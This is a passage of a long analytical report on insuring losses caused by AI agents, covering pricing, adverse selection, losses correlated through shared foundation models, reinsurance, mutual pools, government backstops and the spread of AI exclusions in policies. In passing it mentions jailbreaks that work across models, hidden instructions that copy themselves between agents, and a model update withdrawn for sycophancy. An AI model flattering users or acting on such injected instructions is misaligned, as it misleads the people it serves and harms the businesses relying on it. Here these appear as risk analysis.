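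The method also requires an agent with a clearly defined job. An insurer can compare thousands of invoice payments by agents with the same permissions, but it has no comparable history for an agent that may do anything its owner asks. Xu and colleagues therefore exclude open-ended agents. Insurers could try the method first on refund or invoice agents, whose logs they can match with actual claims.

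### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Adverse selection happens when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, and the riskiest are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers run careful agents that each cause $30,000 of insured losses a year, and half run careless ones that each cause $120,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it expects average losses of $75,000 per customer and charges everyone $125,000. The careful firms would pay only $50,000 if the price reflected their own risk, so many of them leave. Once only careless firms remain, the insurer has to charge $200,000.

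A simulation by Xu and colleagues produced the same spiral. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. The simulator's assumptions affect these amounts but not the mechanism behind the spiral.

Agents that look alike can differ greatly in risk. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and age. The results varied widely between developers, apparently because their safeguards differed. Such differences could lead to adverse selection, but only if buyers know how risky they are, and many may not. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

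*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) describes a study by Ning (2025) of contracts sold through a large US broker between 2019 and 2022. The study found that firms with more past incidents or worse external security scores were more likely to buy cyber cover. This pattern fits adverse selection, but insurers may also have knowingly accepted riskier firms and charged them more.

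Moral hazard begins after the sale, when a customer takes less care because the insurer will pay. Say the retailer employs someone for $60,000 a year to review the agent's work, and this prevents five claims of $20,000. The reviewer saves the retailer $100,000 if it is uninsured, but only $25,000 if it has insurance with a $5,000 retention on each claim. Dismissing the reviewer would then leave the insured retailer $35,000 better off and the insurer $75,000 worse off.

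If the insurer raised the retention to $15,000, the retailer would bear $75,000 of the five losses and the reviewer would again be worth keeping, but the policy would pay only $5,000 per claim. The insurer can avoid that trade-off by making the review a condition of cover, provided it checks that the review takes place. The prospect of a higher premium at renewal also encourages care.

### Whether premiums make agents safer

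AIUC's founders hope that premiums will reward careful businesses, an argument they make with Trout in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. For that to work, insurers have to tell which agents are safer and offer savings large enough to matter.

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, believing that insurers would identify the best security measures and give discounts for them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers did neither. They say most insurers instead sent out questionnaires and set prices by revenue and sector. A questionnaire can show that a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but not that the company forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the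 same, because AI systems are even harder to assess and thorough checks cost money in a competitive market. They prefer regulation that requires audits, tests and incident reports.

The evidence on cyber insurance is mixed. Pain and Romanosky cite one survey in which about 96% of companies bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and another in which 76% had invested more in their defences to apply for cover. Security vendors ran both surveys, and spending more on security does not prove that a company suffers fewer losses. Still, the results suggest that insurers' entry requirements change what companies do.

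Price seems to be a weaker tool than conditions on cover. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, but Ning's study found that insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping cover, not by adjusting prices to risk. A 25% discount would save the retailer $31,250. With the $25,000 it saves in retentions, the total is $56,250, which is less than the reviewer's $60,000 salary. An insurer has more influence if it refuses to cover the agent without a reviewer, unless the retailer can find a less demanding insurer.

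Trout and colleagues see evidence of better loss control in insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums that goes to claims. Between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best 25% and worst 25% of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. But they grouped the insurers by loss ratio, so the best group would look better even if it had only been lucky. It might also have chosen safer customers without making anyone safer.

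Medical malpractice insurance is a more convincing success. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists began a project that pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong and developed safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say experts widely credit the project with much of the improvement. But anaesthetists do similar work in every hospital, while businesses use agents for very different jobs. An AI version would also require insurers to share claims data they might prefer to keep from competitors.

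AI insurers can't just reuse cyber insurers' list of safeguards. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP supplies evidence to underwriters, told Cyber Insurance News in November 2026 that she had examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and that in 329 of them she found no standard cyber control that would have helped. She classified the incidents herself and her business benefits from the conclusion, but it is plausible. Multi-factor authentication, for example, can confirm who is using a system but not whether an authorised agent's refund is correct.

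Insurers also have to offer cover before they can attach conditions to it. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that insurers currently regulate AI "by withdrawal", excluding the risk instead of setting standards. An exclusion gives a business a reason to be careful, because the business bears its own losses, but it doesn't help the business find out which safeguards work.

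### Whether agents are becoming more insurable

The best-known evidence that agents are becoming more insurable is AIUC's estimate, published by Trout and colleagues, that AI incidents fell by about 80% relative to usage between 2023 and 2025. AIUC calculated this from an incident index and a usage index, each an average of several measures set to 1 in 2023. The incident index combines reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, ChatGPT messages, the volume of data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is given double weight.

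By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about a fifth of their 2023 level. AIUC tested the result by leaving out one or two measures at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The decline doesn't depend on any single measure, but this test can't correct a bias that the remaining measures share.

Trout and colleagues list several such problems. The AI Incident Database relies on media coverage and voluntary reports, and they suspect it misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the decline look larger than it was. The companies' disclosures have the opposite effect, because they include harms the companies prevented, and a company that looks harder finds more. There are only three yearly figures, some 2023 data are missing, and businesses have good reason to keep their agents'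 failures private.

A bigger problem for pricing is that the company disclosures in the index include account bans, removed content and reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children. Insurers can learn little from these about how often an agent pays the wrong invoice. The usage index is also based mostly on consumer products. The improvement was much smaller in the one comparison that uses incidents and activity from the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports fell by only 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages from 2024 to 2025, although better detection may have hidden some of the progress.

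Even if the index is right, claims can rise while the rate per use falls. The incident index almost quadrupled in two years because usage grew faster than safety improved. Some of the growth in usage came from new users, who would also pay premiums. But an insurer that charged existing customers a fixed amount while their usage rose sharply could still face something like the fourfold error in the retailer example.

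Trout and colleagues also think the worst losses are growing. They contrast Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a wrong answer in 2022, with the Wolf River suit against Google and with recent wrongful-death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. These are striking cases rather than a representative sample, and a lawsuit may not result in a loss. But it is plausible that, as they argue, models' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, so businesses trust them with work in which mistakes cost more.

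Larger, rarer losses make insurance more expensive even when the expected loss stays the same. An insurer with 100 policies like the retailer's, each with a premium of $125,000 and an expected loss of $75,000, would collect $12.5 million and expect to pay $7.5 million in claims. If every policy produces about five independent payments of $15,000, total claims will stay close to $7.5 million. If each policy instead has a 1% chance of a single $7.5 million payment, the insurer has about a 26% chance of having to make two or more such payments in a year. Two would cost $15 million, which is more than it collected in premiums, so it would need extra capital and would have to charge its customers for holding it.

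## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

The pricing examples so far assume that losses are independent, so a claim from one customer does not change the probability that another will claim. That may be wrong if the customers' agents run on the same foundation model. One fault could then produce thousands of claims in the same week, and an insurer that had estimated every policy's expected loss correctly could still run out of money.

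### Why correlation defeats pooling

Insurers can predict a large group's losses better than any one member's. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, the expected total is $10 million. The insurer also needs to know how far the actual total is likely to stray from that figure, and the usual measure is the standard deviation.

If each of *n* policies has the same loss variance *s*², and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the variance of total losses is *n*·*s*²·(1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*). A correlation of 0 means the losses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they always happen together. The term containing *r* comes from the pairs of policies. Because 1,000 policies make almost 500,000 pairs, even a weak correlation can add a lot to the variance.

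In this example *s* is about $99,500. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $3.1 million, and the insurer will usually pay between $4 million and $16 million. If *r* is 0.05, the standard deviation is about $22.5 million, more than twice the expected total.

Selling more policies solves the problem only if the losses are independent.

| Policies | Expected losses | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, *r* = 0.05 |
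|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $1.0 million (99% of expected losses) | $2.4 million (243%) |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $3.1 million (31%) | $22.5 million (225%) |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $9.9 million (10%) | $223 million (223%) |

A shared model could produce a correlation of 0.05 between policyholders' claims, which is enough to make losses in some years far larger than usual. Suppose all 1,000 policyholders use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes about 23% of them claim. In other years, only about 0.8% claim. The insurer still expects ten claims a year on average, but it pays about $8 million in a normal year and $231 million in a bad one. There is a 90% chance that the fault does not occur in the first ten years, in which case the insurer's record would make the business look safer than it is.

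The insurer also has to hold enough money for a bad year. Trout and colleagues note that solvency rules typically require insurers to withstand a loss expected only once in 200 years. That loss would be about $19 million if the policyholders' losses were independent and about $230 million with the shared model. If investors want 8% a year on the money held above expected claims, their return costs about $720 per policy in the first case and $17,600 in the second. The expected loss per policy is $10,000 in both cases, so a customer with the shared model would pay more for the insurer's capital than for its own expected losses.

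### How a fault could spread

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Elsewhere, Trout and colleagues describe it more narrowly as a share of the market in which businesses pay to connect their software to a provider's model. That excludes models that businesses run on their own computers, so the three companies' share of all agents could be lower.

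A fault at one provider also affects only that provider's customers. If the 1,000 policyholders were split equally among three providers whose faults were independent, the standard deviation would fall from $22.5 million to about $13 million, which is still four times the figure for independent losses.

A bad update is the simplest way for a fault to spread. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable but withdrew the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. If a similar change made a model too willing to grant refunds, every customer service agent built on it might start overpaying at once. The fault can also lie in software that developers add on top of a model. Trout and colleagues cite a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data.

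Other weaknesses can affect agents from more than one provider. Researchers have found jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that work on many models, and hidden instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another. Agents from different companies also connect to tools through common protocols, and a flaw in one protocol could expose every agent that uses it. Trout and colleagues say that such attacks have so far been demonstrations and have not caused a major loss. They also point out that developers rebuild much of this software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread than in older technology.

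Cyber insurers are more familiar with outages, having modelled failures of large cloud companies for years. Three of those companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A provider can also withdraw a model that is working. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, describe how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, and the model returned on 1 July. The withdrawal affected many users at once, but the effect was mild because few businesses can have come to depend on the model in three days.

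Agents could also cause linked losses by reacting to one another. Suppose one retailer's purchasing agent orders extra stock because it predicts a shortage. Other retailers' agents detect the supplier's stock falling and do the same, until their orders create the shortage and leave the retailers with goods they can't sell. No model has failed, and the agents may come from different providers. Trout and colleagues compare this feedback to trading algorithms that cause flash crashes. They report small examples in experiments and online but no catastrophic loss, and guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study the problem full time.

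A court ruling can also cause losses for many policyholders at once. If an appeal court expanded companies' liability for their agents, claims could rise across an insurer's whole portfolio even though no agent had changed.

Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, which Trout and colleagues count as protection against a failure at one provider. A backup works well in an outage, which is obvious, but is less useful after a bad update, because the agent keeps running and its mistakes may go unnoticed for weeks. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even when businesses use different providers.

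### Large losses and linked losses

In remarks to the Financial Times cited by Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company. But he said they can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many policyholders.

A policy's limit caps what the insurer can lose on one customer, but not how many customers can claim at once. A single $25 million claim would be a large loss, but the insurer can plan for it and pay it partly from other customers' premiums. If one fault cost 10,000 policyholders $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion, or about two-thirds of the global cyber insurance market in 2025. Other customers' premiums would help little if many of those customers were claiming too.

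Leung and colleagues, who tested AI threats against six standard criteria for insurability, agree with Kalinich. They conclude that a failure at a foundation model provider violates the requirement that losses be independent, and that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. They go too far, at least for any single insurer, in calling the maximum loss unbounded because the number of users keeps growing. An insurer can calculate its maximum loss by adding up the limits on its policies, although the total may be more than it can pay.

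Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause linked losses, but they can balance one region against another because a hurricane can't strike Florida and Japan at once. Wind speed also gives them some guide to the damage. Businesses in Florida and Japan may use the same AI model, so its failure could affect both at once, and Leung and colleagues see no scale like wind speed for how badly a model has failed.

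They also say that a serious provider failure that caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market would prove them wrong. Some evidence of this kind already exists outside AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide (Afroze, 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*), and insurers went on selling cyber cover. However, that failure was obvious within hours, and a fault that made agents give away money for a month could be much more expensive.

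### Limits, exclusions and exposure tracking

For now, insurers mainly protect themselves with low limits and exclusions, which Trout and colleagues call "blunt (but effective)". An aggregate limit caps what one policyholder can collect in a year, but not what the insurer pays to all its policyholders. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with an aggregate limit of $1 million, could still have to pay $1 billion.

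The insurer can reduce that exposure with a sublimit for failures of a shared provider. In the shared-model example, a $100,000 sublimit would cut the cost of the bad year from $231 million to about $30 million, including about eight ordinary claims that the insurer would still pay in full. But each business hit by the fault would receive only a tenth of its loss.

Trout and colleagues go further and recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including outages, systemic defects and hallucinations. Excluding outages is reasonable because a large outage is easy to identify and can hit everyone at once, but excluding hallucinations could remove much of the cover that buyers of AI insurance want. Most agents rely on a foundation model to decide what to do, so an insurer could blame the model for almost any wrong refund or false promise, and poor logs would make the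 dispute hard to settle.

A narrower exclusion could apply only when the same fault harms many of a provider's customers. Insurers would still cover isolated mistakes, which is how pooling should work. But a business could not tell from its own loss whether it was covered, because cover would depend on how many other customers the fault had harmed.

To know how much it could lose, an insurer has to find out which customers depend on which models. Laux and colleagues, who work for CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to cyber insurers, say this is difficult. A scan from outside can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but can't easily show what for. The insurer can send customers a questionnaire, but the answers soon go out of date.

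Many dependencies are also indirect. A hotel that buys a booking agent may not know which model its vendor uses, let alone which cloud company hosts it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track the share of agents that rely on the same models, cloud companies, tools and data sources, which they say nobody does systematically. CyberCube would profit from selling such information, but an insurer without it can only guess how much it would lose in a bad year.

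### Why reinsurance only partly helps

Reinsurers normally spread risk across many insurers, countries and industries, but shared AI models make that harder. According to the Reinsurance Association of America's *Artificial Intelligence*, few industries remain untouched by AI, so one fault could affect the hospitals, banks and shops that a reinsurer covers. If fifty insurers each passed on a manageable share of their losses from the same year, the total could still be too large for their reinsurer.

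As in the Air Canada example, the payout can depend heavily on whether linked claims count as one loss. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay an insurer's losses above $50 million from any one event. It pays $181 million if the 231 claims in the bad year, at $1 million each, count as one event, and nothing if they count as 231 separate events. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Similar mistakes made by one model at thousands of businesses over several weeks would be even harder to classify.

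Leung and colleagues suggest that reinsurers could treat the failure of a foundation model like a named storm and cover it up to an explicit total, or exclude it and make insurers buy separate cover. Covering it would give businesses more protection, but reinsurers would have to agree on what counts as a failure. An exclusion is easier to write, but insurers that couldn't find separate cover would probably pass it on to their customers. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses as they build up across insurers.

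Reinsurers can also influence how insurers manage the risk before a loss. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to require insurers to report their AI exposure, use consistent wording and exclude the losses most likely to accumulate. The reports could give reinsurers a view of the whole market that no single insurer has.

### The $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. In their account, insurers would suddenly withdraw cover, businesses would stop adopting AI, regulators would react harshly, and investors would pull out.

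The $100 billion is ten times the estimated damage from the CrowdStrike update. It measures damage to the economy, much of which insurers might not have to pay. A total cost to the country of $3 trillion over five years would be about 2% of US output in that period, using the report's figures for the size and growth of the economy. A loss of that size is possible in a severe downturn, but the $100 billion in direct damage would have to multiply thirtyfold to reach it.

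The multiplication does not come from a model of an AI disaster. The report refers readers to two University of Cambridge scenarios, one from 2014 about a malicious "logic bomb" and one from 2015, written with Lloyd's, about a cyberattack on the US power grid. Both are relevant to how a technical failure can damage an economy, but they are more than ten years old and cannot show how businesses would react to a failure of AI agents. Trout and colleagues give no probability for their scenario and call for formal modelling of AI catastrophes. The $100 billion figure is therefore best treated as an illustration. AIUC, which employs the lead author, would benefit if the figure persuaded insurers to act.

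They compare AI insurance with terrorism insurance. Before September 2001, US insurers commonly covered terrorism without charging for it separately, much as they have recently covered AI. After the attacks, many excluded it. Major construction projects halted because lenders required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy, and airlines could not fly without cover. The government first stepped in to keep airlines flying, and later created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which it shares the largest losses with insurers.

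This shows that a lack of insurance can stop economic activity far from the original disaster, but it gives much weaker support for a loss of trillions. Trout and colleagues put the direct cost of the attacks at about $56 billion in 2026 dollars ($42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life). They put the total, including lost output, at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times the direct cost. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage from AI would cost about $270 billion in total. They attribute most of the cost of the attacks to fear and its effect on consumers, and say the retreat of insurers made matters worse.

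The ratio could be higher for AI, because government help limited the damage in 2001 and the US economy now depends heavily on AI investment. The companies most closely tied to AI have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT appeared, so a loss of confidence could spread well beyond the businesses that use agents. Insurers would suffer too, because they own shares and bonds.

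There is also reason to expect a smaller shock, because insurers began excluding AI before a catastrophe, whereas terrorism exclusions came suddenly after one. A business that already knows it has no cover for its agents cannot suddenly lose it. The danger would grow if lenders and large customers began to require AI insurance, because its sudden withdrawal could then stop loans and contracts, as the withdrawal of terrorism cover did in 2001.

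### Mutual insurers for AI

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could manage AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars but would need help with larger ones. One of their proposals is a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, in which the leading AI developers would insure one another against catastrophe. US nuclear power companies already have such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members share the cost of any member's accident, so each has a reason to demand that the others operate safely. A mutual could also fund safety research that benefits all its members but that no single company wants to pay for alone.

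But there are very few leading developers, and pooling works poorly in a small group. If five members shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion. They also build similar products and might share a vulnerability. The members would have to let a body partly owned by their competitors inspect their models, and they may resist this.

A developers' mutual would also not necessarily help the retailer whose agent paid out too many refunds, because it would insure the developers' liability, which their contracts with business customers often cap. Trout and colleagues therefore also discuss changing the law, for example to make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for some catastrophes, or to make the whole industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. Without such changes, the mutual might have plenty of money but few claims to pay.

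Afroze would include the businesses that use AI. Her model is the protection and indemnity clubs through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855. The clubs began after a new British law exposed shipowners to liabilities that ordinary insurers did not want. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance that covers a single claim up to $3.1 billion. Members that neglect safety can pay more or lose their cover.

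Afroze proposes separate pools for financial services, human resources and healthcare. Membership would be compulsory for larger users and vendors, such as organisations that make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year with AI, so that careful companies could not opt out and leave the pool with only the riskier ones. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover money from members that had broken its rules. Each pool would bear the first $50 million of a loss, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

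This would work well for a loss in one sector. If an AI system used only in hospitals caused $300 million of harm, the healthcare pool would pay the first $50 million and the three pools would split the other $250 million equally. The healthcare pool would pay about $133 million in total and the other two about $83 million each.

Sharing losses this way would work badly for a fault in a foundation model that all three sectors use. Suppose that the fault costs each pool $300 million and that the thresholds apply to each pool separately. Each pool bears its own first $50 million and a third of the combined remaining $750 million, for a total of $300 million, which is what it would have paid alone. The shipowners' clubs succeeded in large part because ships rarely sink for the same reason on the same day.

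The plan would also need new laws to make membership compulsory and to protect the pools from antitrust claims, since competitors would be agreeing on prices and safety rules. Leung and colleagues think member-owned insurers are most plausible in sectors whose members use AI in similar ways. Similar members' risks are easier to price, and the members are easier to hold to common standards, but they are more likely to share a fault. Such a pool could handle everyday agent errors but would need outside money for the rest.

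### Catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Insurers could raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds. An investor lends a sum, which a trust holds, and receives high interest for taking the risk that a specified disaster will happen. If it does, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Because the trust already holds the money, the insurer doesn't depend on the investor's ability to pay, but the high interest makes this protection expensive. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues.

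The main obstacle is defining the event that would trigger a bond's payout. Investors prefer a trigger that anyone can measure, and Leung and colleagues say that AI has no accepted trigger of this kind. If a bond paid whenever a leading model was unavailable for 24 hours, the withdrawal of Fable 5 might have triggered it even if insurers had lost almost nothing. A bad update that led agents to pay false invoices for a month would not trigger it, because the model would have stayed online. A bond could instead pay according to insurers' claims, but investors would then have to judge a risk that insurers struggle to price.

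Investors also like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI disaster could cause losses on the bonds and on technology shares at the same time, so investors would probably want even higher interest. Some supporters hope bond prices would show how likely investors think a disaster is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because AI companies know far more about the risk than investors do.

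Governments can carry losses that nobody else can. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of losses from a US nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with anything beyond that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which private insurers would cover the first losses, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds the next, and the government the rest. They prefer the nuclear scheme as a model to the terrorism programme, which they call "a straight subsidy" and which may have encouraged insurers and their customers to take less care. The nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income.

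One objection to a government guarantee is that AI companies would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the worst losses. Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers are exposed anyway, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a large enough disaster. A government that commits in advance, they argue, can charge for its support and demand security measures and openness in return. This is a good argument for setting terms early, but only if the terms are strict. A cheap guarantee with weak conditions would be worse than the present uncertainty, which gives companies some reason to fear that nobody will rescue them.

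A law would also have to define an AI catastrophe and specify who decides when one has happened. A nuclear accident happens at a known plant with a known operator, whereas an AI failure might consist of a million small errors at businesses in every industry. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to be the last remedy to appear, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to create one. They expect sublimits and exclusions for provider failures much sooner, along with experiments in member-owned insurance.

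## How far exclusions and AI cover have spread

Reports that insurers are dropping AI cover often confuse four steps: an insurer files an exclusion with state regulators, the regulators allow it, the insurer adds it to a customer's policy, and the insurer refuses a claim because of it. A business loses cover at the third step and money at the fourth, but nearly all published figures describe the first two.

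### How a filing becomes an exclusion

An admitted insurer files a new form separately in each state where it wants to use the form. Some states must approve the form before the insurer can use it. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* says that under "file-and-use" laws, an insurer can treat a form as approved if the state doesn't reject it within a set time. Insurers may therefore file a form before deciding whether to use it, so that the waiting period starts sooner.

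A count of accepted filings can overstate how widely AI exclusions apply. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" and says that underwriters apply such forms case by case. Suppose an insurer files CG 40 47, the broadest ISO exclusion, in 40 states and 35 accept it by summer, but the insurer attaches it only to the policies of advertising agencies and software firms. A restaurant in one of those 35 states keeps its cover, even though the count would include its state and insurer. The count can also miss exclusions, because surplus-lines insurers generally don't have to file their forms.

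### Which insurers have filed, and what they have said

Leung and colleagues list two filings by W. R. Berkley. The absolute exclusion, which they date to late 2025, applies to D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, and the other filing applies to CGL and other policies. In 2026 a reporter asked a Berkley spokesperson about the absolute exclusion, but the Carrier Management article includes no answer.

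AIG has been more open. It filed generative AI exclusions and told the Illinois regulator that events leading to claims would "likely increase over time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. But it also told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it "has no plans to implement them at this time". Rosanes writes that "adoption moved quickly" and lists AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway as insurers that had filed the ISO forms or their own versions by April 2026. AIG may have decided over the winter to use the exclusions, but the filing is not evidence that it did.

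Leung and colleagues also list exclusions filed by Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia and Frederick Mutual. None of the four appears to have said publicly how widely it will use its exclusion. The forms are not always public, so Leung and colleagues relied on trade press summaries and could confirm only that these filings exclude three of their 55 AI threats.

Chubb shows why a filing to exclude AI is weak evidence that an insurer is abandoning AI risk. The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* lists Chubb among the insurers that had obtained permission to exclude AI. *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said in October 2026 that the industry had dealt with emerging risks before and could take the same approach to AI liability. Chubb is also one of the insurers behind a Google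 Cloud insurance programme that added an AI endorsement in May 2025. These positions are compatible because an insurer may want to exclude AI from a general policy, for which it asks few questions about technology, and still cover it for customers whose systems it understands better.

### Thousands of filings from a few companies

The largest count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. Every state except Minnesota had at least one record, and 2,369 records (58%) were already in force.

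A record in force shows only that an insurer may use a form in a state. An insurer with three forms in 49 states could account for 147 records without attaching an exclusion to any policy, while a form with a single record could be attached to 50,000 policies. The Rosanes article cites the same 2,369 records under a headline saying that ISO's exclusion is already on "thousands of CGL policies", but the real number of policies with an exclusion could be far higher or far lower.

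Insuraviews, a company that turns insurers' filings into searchable data, examined more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Seven large insurers made over 60% of the generative AI exclusion filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%, according to Big "I". The presenters of the findings saw signs of "coordinated form development". The simplest explanation is that the insurers were all copying or adapting the ISO forms.

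About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss has used up the limit of a policy beneath them. A business can therefore keep AI cover in its CGL policy and still lose most of its protection. Suppose AI-written instructions lead to a $5 million injury, and the ladder manufacturer has a $1 million CGL policy with no AI exclusion and a $10 million umbrella policy with one. The CGL insurer pays $1 million and the manufacturer must pay the other $4 million. A broker who checked only the CGL policy would have told the manufacturer that it was covered. Insuraviews expects the insurers that sell the underlying policies to add AI exclusions too.

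### Two approval rates

State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to The Information, as cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Insuraviews, however, gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate of less than 1%.

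Neither source explains the difference, but both figures could be right, and by either measure regulators rarely reject filings. If regulators had approved 41% of the filings and rejected 1%, the other 58% were presumably still pending, withdrawn or closed some other way. Regulators would then have approved about 98% of the filings they decided (41 of 42). A count made later, or one that covered only three large insurers, could easily give 80%.

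When regulators do refuse an exclusion, the usual reasons are overly broad wording, a poor or missing definition of generative AI, wording that removes the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws. One of the Insuraviews presenters concluded that regulators see the exclusions as a standard tool for managing risk rather than a restriction of cover, although an exclusion manages the insurer's risk by restricting the customer's cover.

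### How many policies carry an exclusion

The evidence on actual policies is much thinner. Lerner (2026), in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, wrote in April that the industry was in the early stages of revising its wording. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on CGL policies. In an article republished by Carrier Management, Joe Lam of Verisk said he did not know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions.

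Later reports differ. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through CGL and E&O policies, and warned that most clients had not checked their cover. Both can be true if exclusions started from almost nothing, but the two reports don't establish how common exclusions are. Anywhere from 2% to 40% of policies could carry one.

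No insurer, broker or regulator appears to have published the share of policies renewed in 2026 that gained an AI exclusion. A large broker should soon be able to estimate this share among its clients by comparing their current policies with last year's, because by 1 January 2027 every annual CGL policy will have come up for renewal at least once since the ISO forms became available. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Businesses would learn more from a count of Marsh clients that have such an exclusion than from this warning.

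PYMNTS repeats a claim by PHL Firm that roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are built on ISO forms. This suggests that the exclusions could spread quickly, because they already fit the policies most insurers sell. But the exclusions are optional, so the 82% figure doesn't show how many insurers have adopted them.

Underwriters also differ in how much AI worries them. According to Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. An underwriter who believes this has little reason to insist on an exclusion, particularly if a competitor will renew the policy without one. Insuraviews predicts that some insurers will exclude all AI, while others will restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and can audit. The restored cover would suit a business with good logs of its agents' actions,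 but would help little with tools that staff use without permission.

### Refused claims and paid claims

Public evidence of insurers refusing claims under AI exclusions is as scarce as court rulings on those exclusions. It would probably be scarce even if refusals were fairly common, because the ISO forms are less than a year old, insurers refuse claims in private letters, and many businesses accept the decision or settle. A refusal usually becomes public only when the sum is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

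Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurers had only partly paid, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Public figures for large, partly insured AI-related losses are rare. But the settlement did not arise from an agent's mistake, and it isn't evidence that an AI exclusion works, because the policy limits may simply have been too low to cover $1.5 billion.

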